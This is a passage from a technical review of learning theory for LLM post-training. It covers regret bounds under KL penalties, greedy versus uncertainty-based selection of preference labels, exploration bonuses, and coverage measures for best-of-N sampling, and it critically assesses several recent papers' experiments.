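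The formula still doesn't give a realistic number of comparisons. For a linear reward model on LLaMA's 4,096 features, d is about 19,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 900 billion comparisons. The formula also assumes that repeated judgements of the same pair are independent, which is doubtful if they come from the same person.

The method needs some noise in the judgements. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if judges always choose the better response, the comparisons may not determine the best policy. With three outcomes, we can learn their order from such judgements, but not whether the middle outcome is better than an equal chance of the best or the worst. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the sizes of the reward differences even when the model responds only once to each prompt.

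### Dropping the exploration bonus

Computing the bonus means searching over pairs of reward functions in every round, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the learner doesn't need the bonus. Their greedy algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons, computes the optimal policy for that function, and draws one response from this policy and one from the base model. This is close to ordinary RLHF with repeated rounds of labelling. The regret is still logarithmic in T for both Bradley–Terry and general preferences, but the bound contains d and an additional factor that grows exponentially with η.

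In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For greedy sampling with scores or Bradley–Terry comparisons, they prove

regret = O(η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ)).

For scores, the proof goes as follows:

1. The optimal policy for any reward function with values between 0 and 1 multiplies each base-model probability by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η. The probabilities that two such policies give the same response therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2η).
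2. Take the squared error of the current estimate r̂ on the responses that each earlier policy would generate. With high probability, these errors add up to at most 72 · log(2N·T³/δ). In round t there are t − 1 earlier policies, so the average is at most this number divided by t − 1.
3. The loss in round t is at most η times the squared error of r̂ under another policy of the same form. By step 1, that error is at most e^(2η) times the average in step 2.
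4. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + log T.

A long eluder sequence needs responses that we can't learn anything about from earlier data. Under a strong KL penalty, if a later policy often generates some kind of response, the earlier policies must already have generated it reasonably often. Random sampling near the base model therefore provides the exploration that would otherwise have to come from the bonus.

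For general preferences, the factor is e^(3η). Wang, Hong and Wang also improve the greedy bound that still depends on the eluder dimension. They read the earlier proof as having a term η³e^(9η) in its full dependence on η, and they reduce this to ηe^η.

### How strong the penalty has to be

The factor e^(2η) is about 7 at η = 1 and about 500 million at η = 10. The proof for scores gives explicit constants, so we can calculate when the bound becomes informative:

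regret ≤ η + 72 · η · e^(2η) · (1 + log T) · log(2N·T³/δ).

A natural comparison is a developer who never trains the model. By Hoeffding's lemma, the base model falls short of the optimum by at most η/8 per round, and never by more than 1. The table shows how many rounds the bound takes to fall below this loss, with only 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05.

| η | β | e^(2η) | Rounds until the bound is informative |
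|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.9 million |
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 | 36 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.4 quadrillion |

The bound is smallest where training changes the model least. At η = 1, a perfect learner can improve the objective by at most 0.125. A better proof might reduce the constant 72. If it were 1, the number of rounds would fall to about 27,000 at η = 1, similar to the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, but would still be 15 trillion at η = 10.

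In practice, developers use weak KL penalties. The default in the original DPO paper was β = 0.1, which corresponds to η = 10. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, or η = 50, for which e^(2η) is about 10^43. These conversions assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a reward model's scores cover a wider range, the exponent grows in proportion. Some RLVR recipes have no KL penalty, which makes the greedy bound infinite.

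The optimistic bound does not contain e^(2η), so it is smaller when the penalty is weak. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller only if e^(2η) · log T is less than d. For the linear reward model with d = 19,000 and 31,000 rounds, this requires η below about 3.8, or β above 0.27. At the KL weights of DPO and InstructGPT, the optimistic bound is therefore smaller for this model. But it is not useful either, because with all constants set to 1, this √T bound falls below a loss of 1 per round only after 412 million rounds. That number is d times the logarithm of the model's covering number, about 21,700.

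For a neural network, the eluder dimension can exceed any realistic number of rounds. The summed version of d can then be as large as T, and both optimistic bounds exceed the largest possible regret. The greedy bound still shrinks relative to T, but far too slowly to be useful at realistic KL weights.

Zhao and colleagues connect their logarithmic rate to the observation that RLHF improves large models with only tens of thousands of samples. The theory supports this connection qualitatively by explaining why a KL penalty makes learning easier and why developers can often sample from the current policy without an exploration bonus. But the bounds exceed the number of labels used in practice by factors of thousands or more, so developers can't use them to decide how many labels to buy.

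Part of the excess comes from using the largest probability ratio that the penalty allows. In the earlier example with an evasive, a half-right and a correct response, the correct response becomes 19 times as likely at η = 10, whereas step 1 of the proof allows a factor of 22,000. Coverage measures use the actual ratios.

### Simulations of greedy and optimistic sampling

Wang, Hong and Wang compared greedy sampling with optimism on an artificial problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each strategy for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds and varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of η. At large values, the policy became concentrated on a few responses, greedy sampling could get stuck on poor ones, and optimism did better.

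The direction agrees with the theory, but the problem is too small to test the bounds closely. With nine prompt–response pairs and λ = 1, the summed eluder dimension is at most about 60. If we ignore constants, the optimistic bound is therefore smaller once η reaches about 1.

Wu, Yang and colleagues found a slightly different result at η = 1. They simulated comparisons of six fixed responses, with preferences linear in the features. Greedy sampling learned at a similar rate to the optimistic methods but ended with slightly higher regret. The two teams' results may differ because of the type of feedback or the size of the bonus, which each team had to choose. Neither simulation involves a language model, so they do not show at what KL weight a real RLHF run would start to benefit from an exploration bonus.

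### Feedback in words

A written critique can contain much more information than a score or a comparison. Xu and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension to critiques by separating the feedback the learner observes from the reward it must predict. A hypothesis is a text that describes the task well enough to determine both. In Battleship, it could describe a possible arrangement of the hidden ships. A verifier checks whether each hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far. A new action counts towards the transfer eluder dimension if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier actions but predict different rewards for the new action.

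In their idealized reasoning problem, pass-or-fail feedback forces the learner to search through whole solutions. If a critic points out the first mistake instead, the learner can keep the steps before it and try another option for the wrong one. The numbers of attempts needed for each step then add up instead of multiplying, so a critique that divides the problem this way can reduce the number of rounds exponentially. A comment that only repeats whether the solution passed gives no such advantage.

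The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates and the learner to interpret the feedback correctly. The feedback may be noisy, but the true hypothesis must fit it on average at least as well as any other. A critic that regularly praises the same wrong step could violate this condition, and more rounds of its feedback would not correct the error.

Xu and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm called HELiX. It discards hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. HELiX's regret is of order T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d_TE, up to logarithmic factors, where N is now the covering number of the set of hypotheses and d_TE is the transfer eluder dimension. The dependence on T improves to √T if the verifier measures errors with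 a squared loss.

The practical version of HELiX uses a language model for each step. The model writes several lines of reasoning that fit the feedback so far, which serve as the hypotheses. It then proposes the best action for each hypothesis and scores every action under all of them. The Battleship and Minesweeper tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. HELiX beat a baseline with a single line of reasoning by a large margin in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most.

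Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, because HELiX evaluates several hypotheses and actions for each move. But a version without the check for agreement also did worse than the full algorithm, so stopping exploration at the right time seems to matter too. The main experiments compared strategies for using the same feedback, not different kinds of feedback.

The transfer eluder dimension can also greatly overstate how hard a problem is to learn. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. A large dimension is therefore not evidence that a form of feedback is inefficient.

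## Choosing which responses to label by uncertainty

The optimistic algorithms suggest labeling responses on which plausible reward functions disagree. Under a strong KL penalty, greedy sampling provably doesn't need this rule. But most developers use weak penalties, so choosing responses this way might reduce the number of labels needed. In experiments on language models, results have ranged from a tenfold reduction in labels to worse performance than random choice.

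### The bonus for a linear reward

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the uncertainty U has an exact formula. Let φ be a response's feature vector and φ₁, …, φₙ those of the responses already labelled. Two reward functions whose weights differ by v give rewards that differ by ⟨v,φ⟩. Replace the constant λ in the earlier definition of U with λ‖v‖², so that the length of v no longer matters. Then

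U(φ) = max over v of |⟨v,φ⟩| / √(vᵀΣv), where Σ = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨v,φ⟩| is at most √(vᵀΣv) · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), and v = Σ⁻¹φ reaches this limit. Therefore

U(φ) = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

Theorists call this the elliptical bonus because, in two dimensions, the feature vectors with equal bonus form an ellipse. In an example with two features and λ = 1, if annotators have labelled nine responses that each have features (1, 0), then Σ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

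| Response | Features | Bonus now | Bonus after one label for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mixed | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| New | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A tenth label for the repeated response would lower its bonus only from 0.32 to 0.30. When a label compares two responses, φ is the difference between their feature vectors, so a pair of paraphrases has a bonus close to zero.

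The formula does not use the labels, so the bonus measures how novel a response is, and a novel response can be obviously bad. The rule reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of responses the model has to generate. If the new kind of response makes up 1% of what the model writes, about one in 100 randomly labeled responses will be of that kind. The bonus picks it out as soon as it appears, but the model still has to write about 100 responses first.

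### Novelty measured from hidden states

A language model already computes features of every response it writes. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) average the model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of a response and randomly project the average onto 512 dimensions. Their method, RepExp, uses the resulting vector φ in the squared bonus φᵀΣ⁻¹φ.

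The researchers first tested RepExp without any training. For each question, a model generated a pool of at least 6,400 responses. RepExp picked one at random and then kept adding the response with the largest bonus, given those already picked. A program checked the picked responses in order, and the researchers counted how many checks it took to find a correct one. The baseline drew responses from the same pool at random.

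The tests used Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. RepExp beat random selection for most combinations of model and task. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it improved efficiency by more than 50% on four of the five benchmarks. The gains were largest on hard questions. On the hardest puzzles in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks as with random selection.

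The weakest models gained nothing from RepExp or did worse with it. It also failed to help when the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes responses more random. Both failures are consistent with the formula, because weak models may have poor features and incoherent text can look novel. Averaging features over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token's features.

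Selecting responses from a large pool is worthwhile only if checking a response takes far more resources than generating one. This is true of protein design, where the real check is laboratory work. RepExp reduced the average number of checks in protein design from 240 to 6.7, although these checks used a structure-prediction model instead of laboratory work.

Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus, multiplied by 0.01, to the reward in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems the model solved in a few attempts, but with many attempts the model solved fewer than it had before GRPO. RepExp prevented this decline. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as ordinary GRPO did in 256, though each training step took 37% longer. A simpler method that gives more reward to unlikely correct responses did slightly better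 than RepExp on AIME with fewer than 64 attempts, and worse with more.

This result is limited as evidence about exploration because the researchers switched off the bonus whenever all eight responses to a question were wrong. They found that using it in those cases hurt performance. With equal rewards, the bonus alone would have decided which wrong answers to reinforce. But in theory, exploration should help most on questions the model cannot yet solve. In this experiment, the bonus preserved variety on questions the model could already sometimes solve, and any new solutions to the others had to come from what the model learned on those questions.

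### A tenfold saving in labels

The strongest result for uncertainty-based selection comes from a Google DeepMind team that includes Van Roy, one of the two inventors of the eluder dimension. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters by RLHF. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
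2. One hundred small networks on top of the reward model each predict how likely one response is to beat the other.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.
4. The 64 new labels update the reward model, which then updates the language model.

The reward model with its hundred small networks is an epistemic neural network, which outputs a range of plausible predictions instead of one. Each small network combines a fixed random part with a trained part. The random parts make the predictions disagree at first, and training brings them together on responses that resemble labelled ones. The ensemble therefore replaces the elliptical formula without requiring a linear reward, and it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

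In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", and only this pair would teach the reward model anything.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Offline RLHF here means collecting all the comparisons from the starting model before any training. The algorithm saves only labels, because it generates about 32 responses per label while offline RLHF generates about 4, so the two runs generate roughly the same number of responses.

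All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it computed a Bradley–Terry probability and used that probability to draw the winner at random. The same simulator measured the win rates on 1,000 new prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model exploits the simulator's mistakes. The simulator's judgements also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and come from a single reward function, whereas real annotators disagree with one another. The experiment therefore shows the tenfold reduction in labels only for a consistent simulated judge.

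Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They fit a win-rate curve of the form 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b) to each algorithm, where n is the number of labels, and extend both curves. For offline RLHF, this means estimating the win rate at a billion labels, 5,000 times more than the largest run. The projection depends heavily on the fitted curves. For the saving to grow from tenfold to thousandfold, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold, and with equal exponents it would stay tenfold.

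The tenfold figure compares two complete systems, which differ in more than how they choose pairs. The team also tested intermediate versions:

- Periodic RLHF collects new comparisons from the latest model after every 25,600 labels and retrains. It did much better than offline RLHF.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels but picks two of the 16 responses at random. It also did much better than offline RLHF.
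- Adding the ensemble and choosing the most uncertain pair brought a further large improvement. The added network layers are unlikely to explain it, since they did not help the other versions.
- Without a small positive constant added to every training signal, online RLHF improved at first and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or keeping an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results.
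- Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, did only somewhat better than offline RLHF.

So uncertainty contributed to the saving, but so did fresh data and a stabilizing trick unrelated to the eluder dimension. Some of the differences may also reflect tuning, because the team developed each version by trial and error.

### Informative comparisons can be poor training examples

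Choosing the most uncertain pair gave the opposite result when the labels were used directly for DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models and used an ensemble like the one above to choose a pair. A language model judged the responses. The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO.

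| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen 3 model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team estimates that differences below 0.8 points after DPO, or 2 points for reward models, could be noise. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random pairs for DPO and about as good for reward modelling. Pairs with a large plausible gap did far better. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat DPO on 60,000 random pairs.

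Most of this gain does not require uncertainty estimates. Pairing a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model needs no judge and gave the best DPO result, but it did badly for reward modelling and with two other preference-optimization algorithms. The advantage over random pairs also varies by benchmark. For the largest plausible gap, it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Mathematics gained 1.6 points more than with random pairs, and instruction following gained nothing.

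Much of the conflict with the DeepMind result probably comes from how the labels are used. In the DeepMind work, labels train a reward model, and the policy then learns partly from the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair. If both responses are good, DPO still lowers the probability of one relative to the other, even though the choice between them may be nearly arbitrary.

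*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends training a reward model on near-ties, which are pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards. It proves a bound on the number of labels needed and reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results than earlier methods. The Bradley–Terry curve supports this advice because it is steepest at a tie, where a comparison gives the most information about the reward difference. The advice holds only for responses whose features differ, since two paraphrases are also a near-tie but comparing them teaches the reward model little. A developer therefore needs to know whether the labels will train a reward model or a policy before choosing which pairs to label.

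*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for selecting response pairs in online DPO, where the current model writes the responses. The rule first chooses the prompts to which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. Across several judges and four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

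The active rule's one clear benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness against a safety reward model, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while the active rule left them unchanged. But the experiment is only an indirect test of the eluder rule, because a model's responses to a prompt can be unpredictable even when the reward model estimates their rewards accurately.

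### Exploration bonuses in preference optimization

Instead of estimating uncertainty, some methods add a bonus to the reward model's training objective, equal to the highest value that any policy could achieve under the fitted reward. The bonus is meant to favour optimistic reward functions and so lead the policy to unexplored responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty this bonus does not change the policy.

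In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the highest achievable value for a prompt x is β log Z(x). Adding the same constant to the reward model's score for every response to x raises this value without changing the fit to the comparisons or the optimal policy, so a bonus for raising it gives no response an advantage over another. With some penalties other than KL, the same bonus even pulls the policy towards responses that the base model already gives often. Earlier methods such as SELM and VPO start from this bonus, but their implementations use approximations that turn it into a different and often useful one.

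The proposed replacement lowers the policy's probability of producing responses that the base model tends to produce. In practice, it does this only for responses that lost a comparison. With Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 73.1% for iterative DPO, 74.2% for SELM, and between 74.3% and 75.0% for three versions of the replacement. The uncorrected bonus scored the same as DPO, as expected from the proof.

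The gains were larger when the researchers trained only on mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, a filter meant to select problems that need exploration. With the method, models solved an average of 62–63% of test problems within 16 attempts, compared with 57% with DPO. This supports the idea that exploration helps most when good responses are rare, even though the method uses the base model's probabilities as a substitute for uncertainty.

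*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the elliptical bonus. Its method, DEPO, applies the bonus to the difference between two responses' hidden-state features and adds it to an online DPO objective. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% for DPO. A reward model supplied both the training labels and these win rates. Doubling the bonus's weight, or dividing it by 10, lowered DEPO's win rate to about 72%.

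Uncertainty probably explains little of that gain. The added term raises the probability of sampled responses regardless of their uncertainty, and the bonus only adjusts how strongly it does so. The bonus is added inside the σ curve and scaled to 0.02 for a comparison of median uncertainty, which changes that comparison's weight in the gradient by at most 2%. A run with the bonus set to zero and the rest of the term unchanged would show how much of the gain comes from uncertainty.

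The other evidence for DEPO's mechanism is also weak. Its regret bound replaces the usual d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ is the smallest average squared feature in any direction. For feature vectors of length at most 1, γ cannot exceed 1/d, so the new expression is never smaller than the old one. The paper also reports that the labelled comparisons cover 81% of the 512 available dimensions with DEPO and 73% with DPO, but that ten directions hold 59% of the variance with DEPO and 69% with DPO. By the paper's definition of coverage, this concentration would limit coverage to about 6%.

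### How much of the saving the theory predicted

Eluder theory gives a reason to expect that choosing responses by uncertainty reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't predict by how much. Suppose a reward depends on 4,096 features, every feature vector has length 1, and λ = 1. Each label adds 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, so after 20,000 labels their average is 5.9. Some direction must then have a bonus of at least 1/√5.9 = 0.41, compared with 1 at the start, however well the learner chose which responses to label. If only 50 directions mattered, the same calculation would give 0.05. The success of RLHF with 20,000 labels suggests that far fewer than 4,096 directions matter, but the theory doesn't give the number.

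The advantage of choosing by uncertainty over random selection depends on how evenly the model's own responses cover the important directions. If one direction gets a tenth of the coverage it would get under an even spread, random selection needs about ten times as many labels to learn it equally well. If coverage is already even, choosing by uncertainty gains nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest similarly that they got a negative result because responses from the current policy are informative enough without selection. A developer could use hidden states to check coverage before paying for any labels, but would still have to guess which directions affect the reward.

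The quality of the features also matters more than the formula for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares a linear reward head that uses the elliptical formula with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. It scores each on whether its confident predictions about human preferences are correct. The linear head did best in most settings, but not all. The size and prior training of the underlying model made the most difference.

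The linear head and the ensemble of small networks worked much better on top of models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Developers can download such models for general chat, but there may be no comparable model for a specialized field where labels are expensive. Uncertainty estimates may therefore be least reliable in the fields where they could save the most money.

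## Base-model coverage and best-of-N sampling

An uncertainty bonus can pick a rare correct solution out of thousands of responses, but this and other ways of choosing which responses to label help only if the model generates some good ones. Theorists measure the base model's coverage of good responses in three ways, and the results can differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Three measures of coverage

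Two of the measures compare the base model with a target policy π*, which produces the responses a developer wants.

- The coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over all prompts and responses.
- The coverage profile, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define, is the probability that this ratio is at least N when the response comes from the target policy: Cov_N = P[π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x) ≥ N].
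- Response coverage, which Huang and colleagues use, is the average of 1/p(x) over prompts, where p(x) is the probability that the base model's response to prompt x is optimal. A model needs 1/p(x) attempts on average to produce its first optimal response.

Smaller values are better for all three. They are closely related if the target policy is the base model restricted to optimal responses, because this restriction multiplies the probability of every optimal response to x by 1/p(x). The coefficient is then the largest value of 1/p(x) across prompts, response coverage is its average, and Cov_N is the share of prompts on which it is at least N.

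Other targets can make the base model look much worse. Suppose it solves a problem once in 500 attempts and has 1,000 equally likely ways of writing the solution. If the target keeps all 1,000 equally likely, the ratio is 500. If the target always writes the same one, the ratio is 500,000, even though an answer checker would accept any of them.

### How many samples best-of-N needs

If the checker makes no mistakes, best-of-N fails on a prompt only when all N responses are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N because the responses are independent. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the failure probability is at most e^(−pN), and log(1/ε)/p samples are enough to keep it below ε. For p = 1/500 and a failure rate of 5%, this is 500 × log 20, or about 1,500 samples. With 500 samples, the average number needed for a first success, best-of-N fails 37% of the time.

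When p varies between prompts, we can use the fact that e^(−t) is less than 1/t for every positive t. The failure probability on each prompt is then at most 1/(pN), and averaging over prompts gives the guarantee that Huang and colleagues state:

failure rate ≤ response coverage / N.

If p is 1/500 on every prompt, this bound asks for 10,000 samples, almost seven times as many as necessary. It can be much looser when some prompts are far harder than others, as with Model B in this example:

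| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an optimal response | 1/500 on every prompt | 1/2 on 90% of prompts, one in a million on the rest |
| Coverage coefficient | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Response coverage | 500 | about 100,000 |
| Cov₁₆ | 100% | 10% |
| Cov₁₀₀₀ | 0% | 10% |
| Failure rate of best-of-16 | 97% | 10% |
| Failure rate of best-of-1,500 | 5% | 10% |

Model B's response coverage comes almost entirely from a tenth of the prompts. On the others, two samples are enough on average. A developer who can draw at most 16 samples per prompt and picks the model with the better response coverage would pick Model A, which fails almost every time. The profile separates the two groups of prompts and accounts for the number of samples through N.

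Chen, Huang and colleagues use the profile to prove upper and lower bounds on how far best-of-N falls short of the target policy. If Cov_M is at most 1/2, then 2M · log(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the expected reward to within Cov_M + ε of the target policy's. For any model, target and N, there is also a reward function for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. This function gives a reward of 1 to exactly those responses that are at least 2N times as likely under the target policy as under the base model. The base model's total probability for these responses is at most 1/(2N) times the target's, so the chance that N draws include one is at most half the chance that a single draw from the target policy is one.

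The second result relies on a reward function chosen to make the model fail. A real checker may also accept responses that the base model often writes, so a poor profile doesn't prove that best-of-N will fail on a particular task.

### Why lower cross-entropy can mean worse coverage

Developers usually monitor pretraining and supervised fine-tuning by the cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over held-out text. It equals KL(π_D ‖ π), the KL divergence between the data distribution π_D and the model, plus a constant that training can't change. This divergence averages log(π_D(y|x)/π(y|x)) over the data, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the model's own responses. With π_D as the target, the coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same log ratio. So a low average should limit the tail, and Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that for N above e,

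Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π) / log(N/e).

To see why, let X be the ratio π_D/π. The quantity log X − 1 + 1/X is never negative, and its average over the data is at most the KL divergence. Whenever X is at least N, the quantity is at least log(N/e). For N > e, Markov's inequality then shows that the probability of X being at least N is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e).

The bound is of little use for long responses because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.02 per token comes to 20 over 1,000 tokens. For N = 1,024, the bound on Cov_N is then 20/5.9, or 3.4, which is uninformative because Cov_N is a probability and can't exceed 1. The bound doesn't fall below 1 until N reaches 1.3 billion, and it doesn't fall to 10% until N is about 10^87. No general argument can improve the bound much, because it is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions.

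Cross-entropy can also favour the wrong model. In an experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues, small GPT-2-style transformers had to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. A parity rule determined the correct path on 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule did on the other 10%. Which rule applied depended on a feature of the whole graph that was too hard for the model to learn. In a simplified version, two models can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, and each divides its probability between the two candidate paths.

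| Probability of majority / minority path | Cross-entropy | Correct on first attempt | Cov₄ | Correct within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 82% | 10% | 95.7% |

The second model has the lowest cross-entropy possible without distinguishing the graphs. It does better on the first attempt but worse with eight attempts, because it rarely tries the minority path. The trained transformers behaved similarly. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept falling, while the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse. Across checkpoints, the two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N.

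Longer training can have this effect on language models too. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that pass@N on mathematical reasoning can fall as cross-entropy fine-tuning continues, and they attribute this to overconfidence.

### Why maximum likelihood still tends to give good coverage

Next-token prediction is a form of maximum likelihood: it chooses the model that gives the training data the highest probability. It often gives better coverage than the KL bound suggests, even though its cross-entropy can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose 0.1% of responses are of a rare kind and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the rare kind never appears in the training set. If so, the maximum-likelihood model gives it zero probability, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001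 for every N, because the model misses only 0.1% of responses.

Chen, Huang and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. It assumes realizability, here that the model class contains the data distribution. The argument has four steps:

1. If Cov_N is large for some model, then on a similar share of the training examples this model gives the response roughly N times less probability than the true distribution does.
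2. Each of these examples lowers the model's log-likelihood by about log N relative to the truth.
3. The model can make up for this on the other examples only by fitting them better than the truth does. The logarithm of the class's covering number limits how much it can gain in this way.
4. The maximum-likelihood model has at least as high a likelihood as the truth, so it can't have many examples of the first kind.

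With n examples, Cov_N is therefore at most of order

(1/log N) · log N(ε)/n + log N(c · log N)/n,

plus small terms. Here N(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every log-probability in the class to within ε, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks as the sampling budget N grows. The second needs only a very coarse cover, since it just has to detect ratios of about N. Neither term contains the length of the response explicitly, whereas the comparable bound on KL divergence has an extra factor that can grow in proportion to length.

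A second graph experiment tested the effect of path length, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Of these graphs, 94% had a single valid path, and the rest followed patterns that the model could not learn from the available data. After training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, but the coverage profile did not depend on it. This is because a longer path adds to the KL divergence on each unlearnable graph, while these graphs can raise the coverage profile by at most their share of the data. The researchers designed the task to demonstrate this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is in ordinary text.

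Like other covering-number bounds, the theorem's bound is too large to be useful for real models. Counting the possible settings of the 16-bit weights in a 4-billion-parameter model gave log N(ε)/n of about 97,000 on 456,285 examples. Dividing by log 1,024 lowers this to about 14,000, but a bound on a probability is useful only if it is below 1. The theorem explains why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy, but a developer can't use it to work out how much data to collect.

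It also describes an exact maximum-likelihood model, which developers only approximate. For models that are linear in fixed features, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can have poor coverage on long responses. Dividing each update by roughly the size of its gradient removes the dependence on length. The Adam optimizer does something similar for each weight separately, and they suggest, without proof, that it may have the same advantage.

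### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

A developer can't compute the coverage profile from ordinary data, because the data contain responses but not their true probabilities π_D(y|x). Distillation is an exception, since there the teacher model supplies the probabilities. For choosing among a few checkpoints, Chen, Huang and colleagues use the other checkpoints as stand-ins for the truth:

1. For each pair of checkpoints, count the held-out examples to which one gives at least N times as much probability as the other.
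2. Score each checkpoint by the largest share of examples on which any single rival beats it by this factor.
3. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest score.

In the graph example with N = 4, the 0.5/0.5 model gives the minority path five times as much probability as the 0.9/0.1 model does. This ratio exceeds N, so the 0.9/0.1 model scores 10%. The 0.9/0.1 model never gives a path more than 1.8 times the probability that the 0.5/0.5 model gives it, so the 0.5/0.5 model scores zero and wins. In the graph experiment itself, selecting checkpoints by tournament also worked better for best-of-N than selecting them by lowest KL divergence.

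The tournament's guarantee does not need realizability, and its complexity term is small. With |Π| = 10 checkpoints and n = 10,000 examples, log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 0.0005 at δ = 0.05. However, the comparison with the best checkpoint is weaker. When N = 1,024, one version of the theorem bounds the winner's profile at 32,768 samples by a constant times the best checkpoint's profile at 32 samples, plus 1/32 and the complexity term.

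### Pass@N as a practical substitute

Most experiments measure pass@N instead, the share of prompts for which at least one of N responses is correct. This equals the expected reward of best-of-N with a perfect checker. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well pass@N predicts a model's performance after reinforcement learning in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by GRPO, and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

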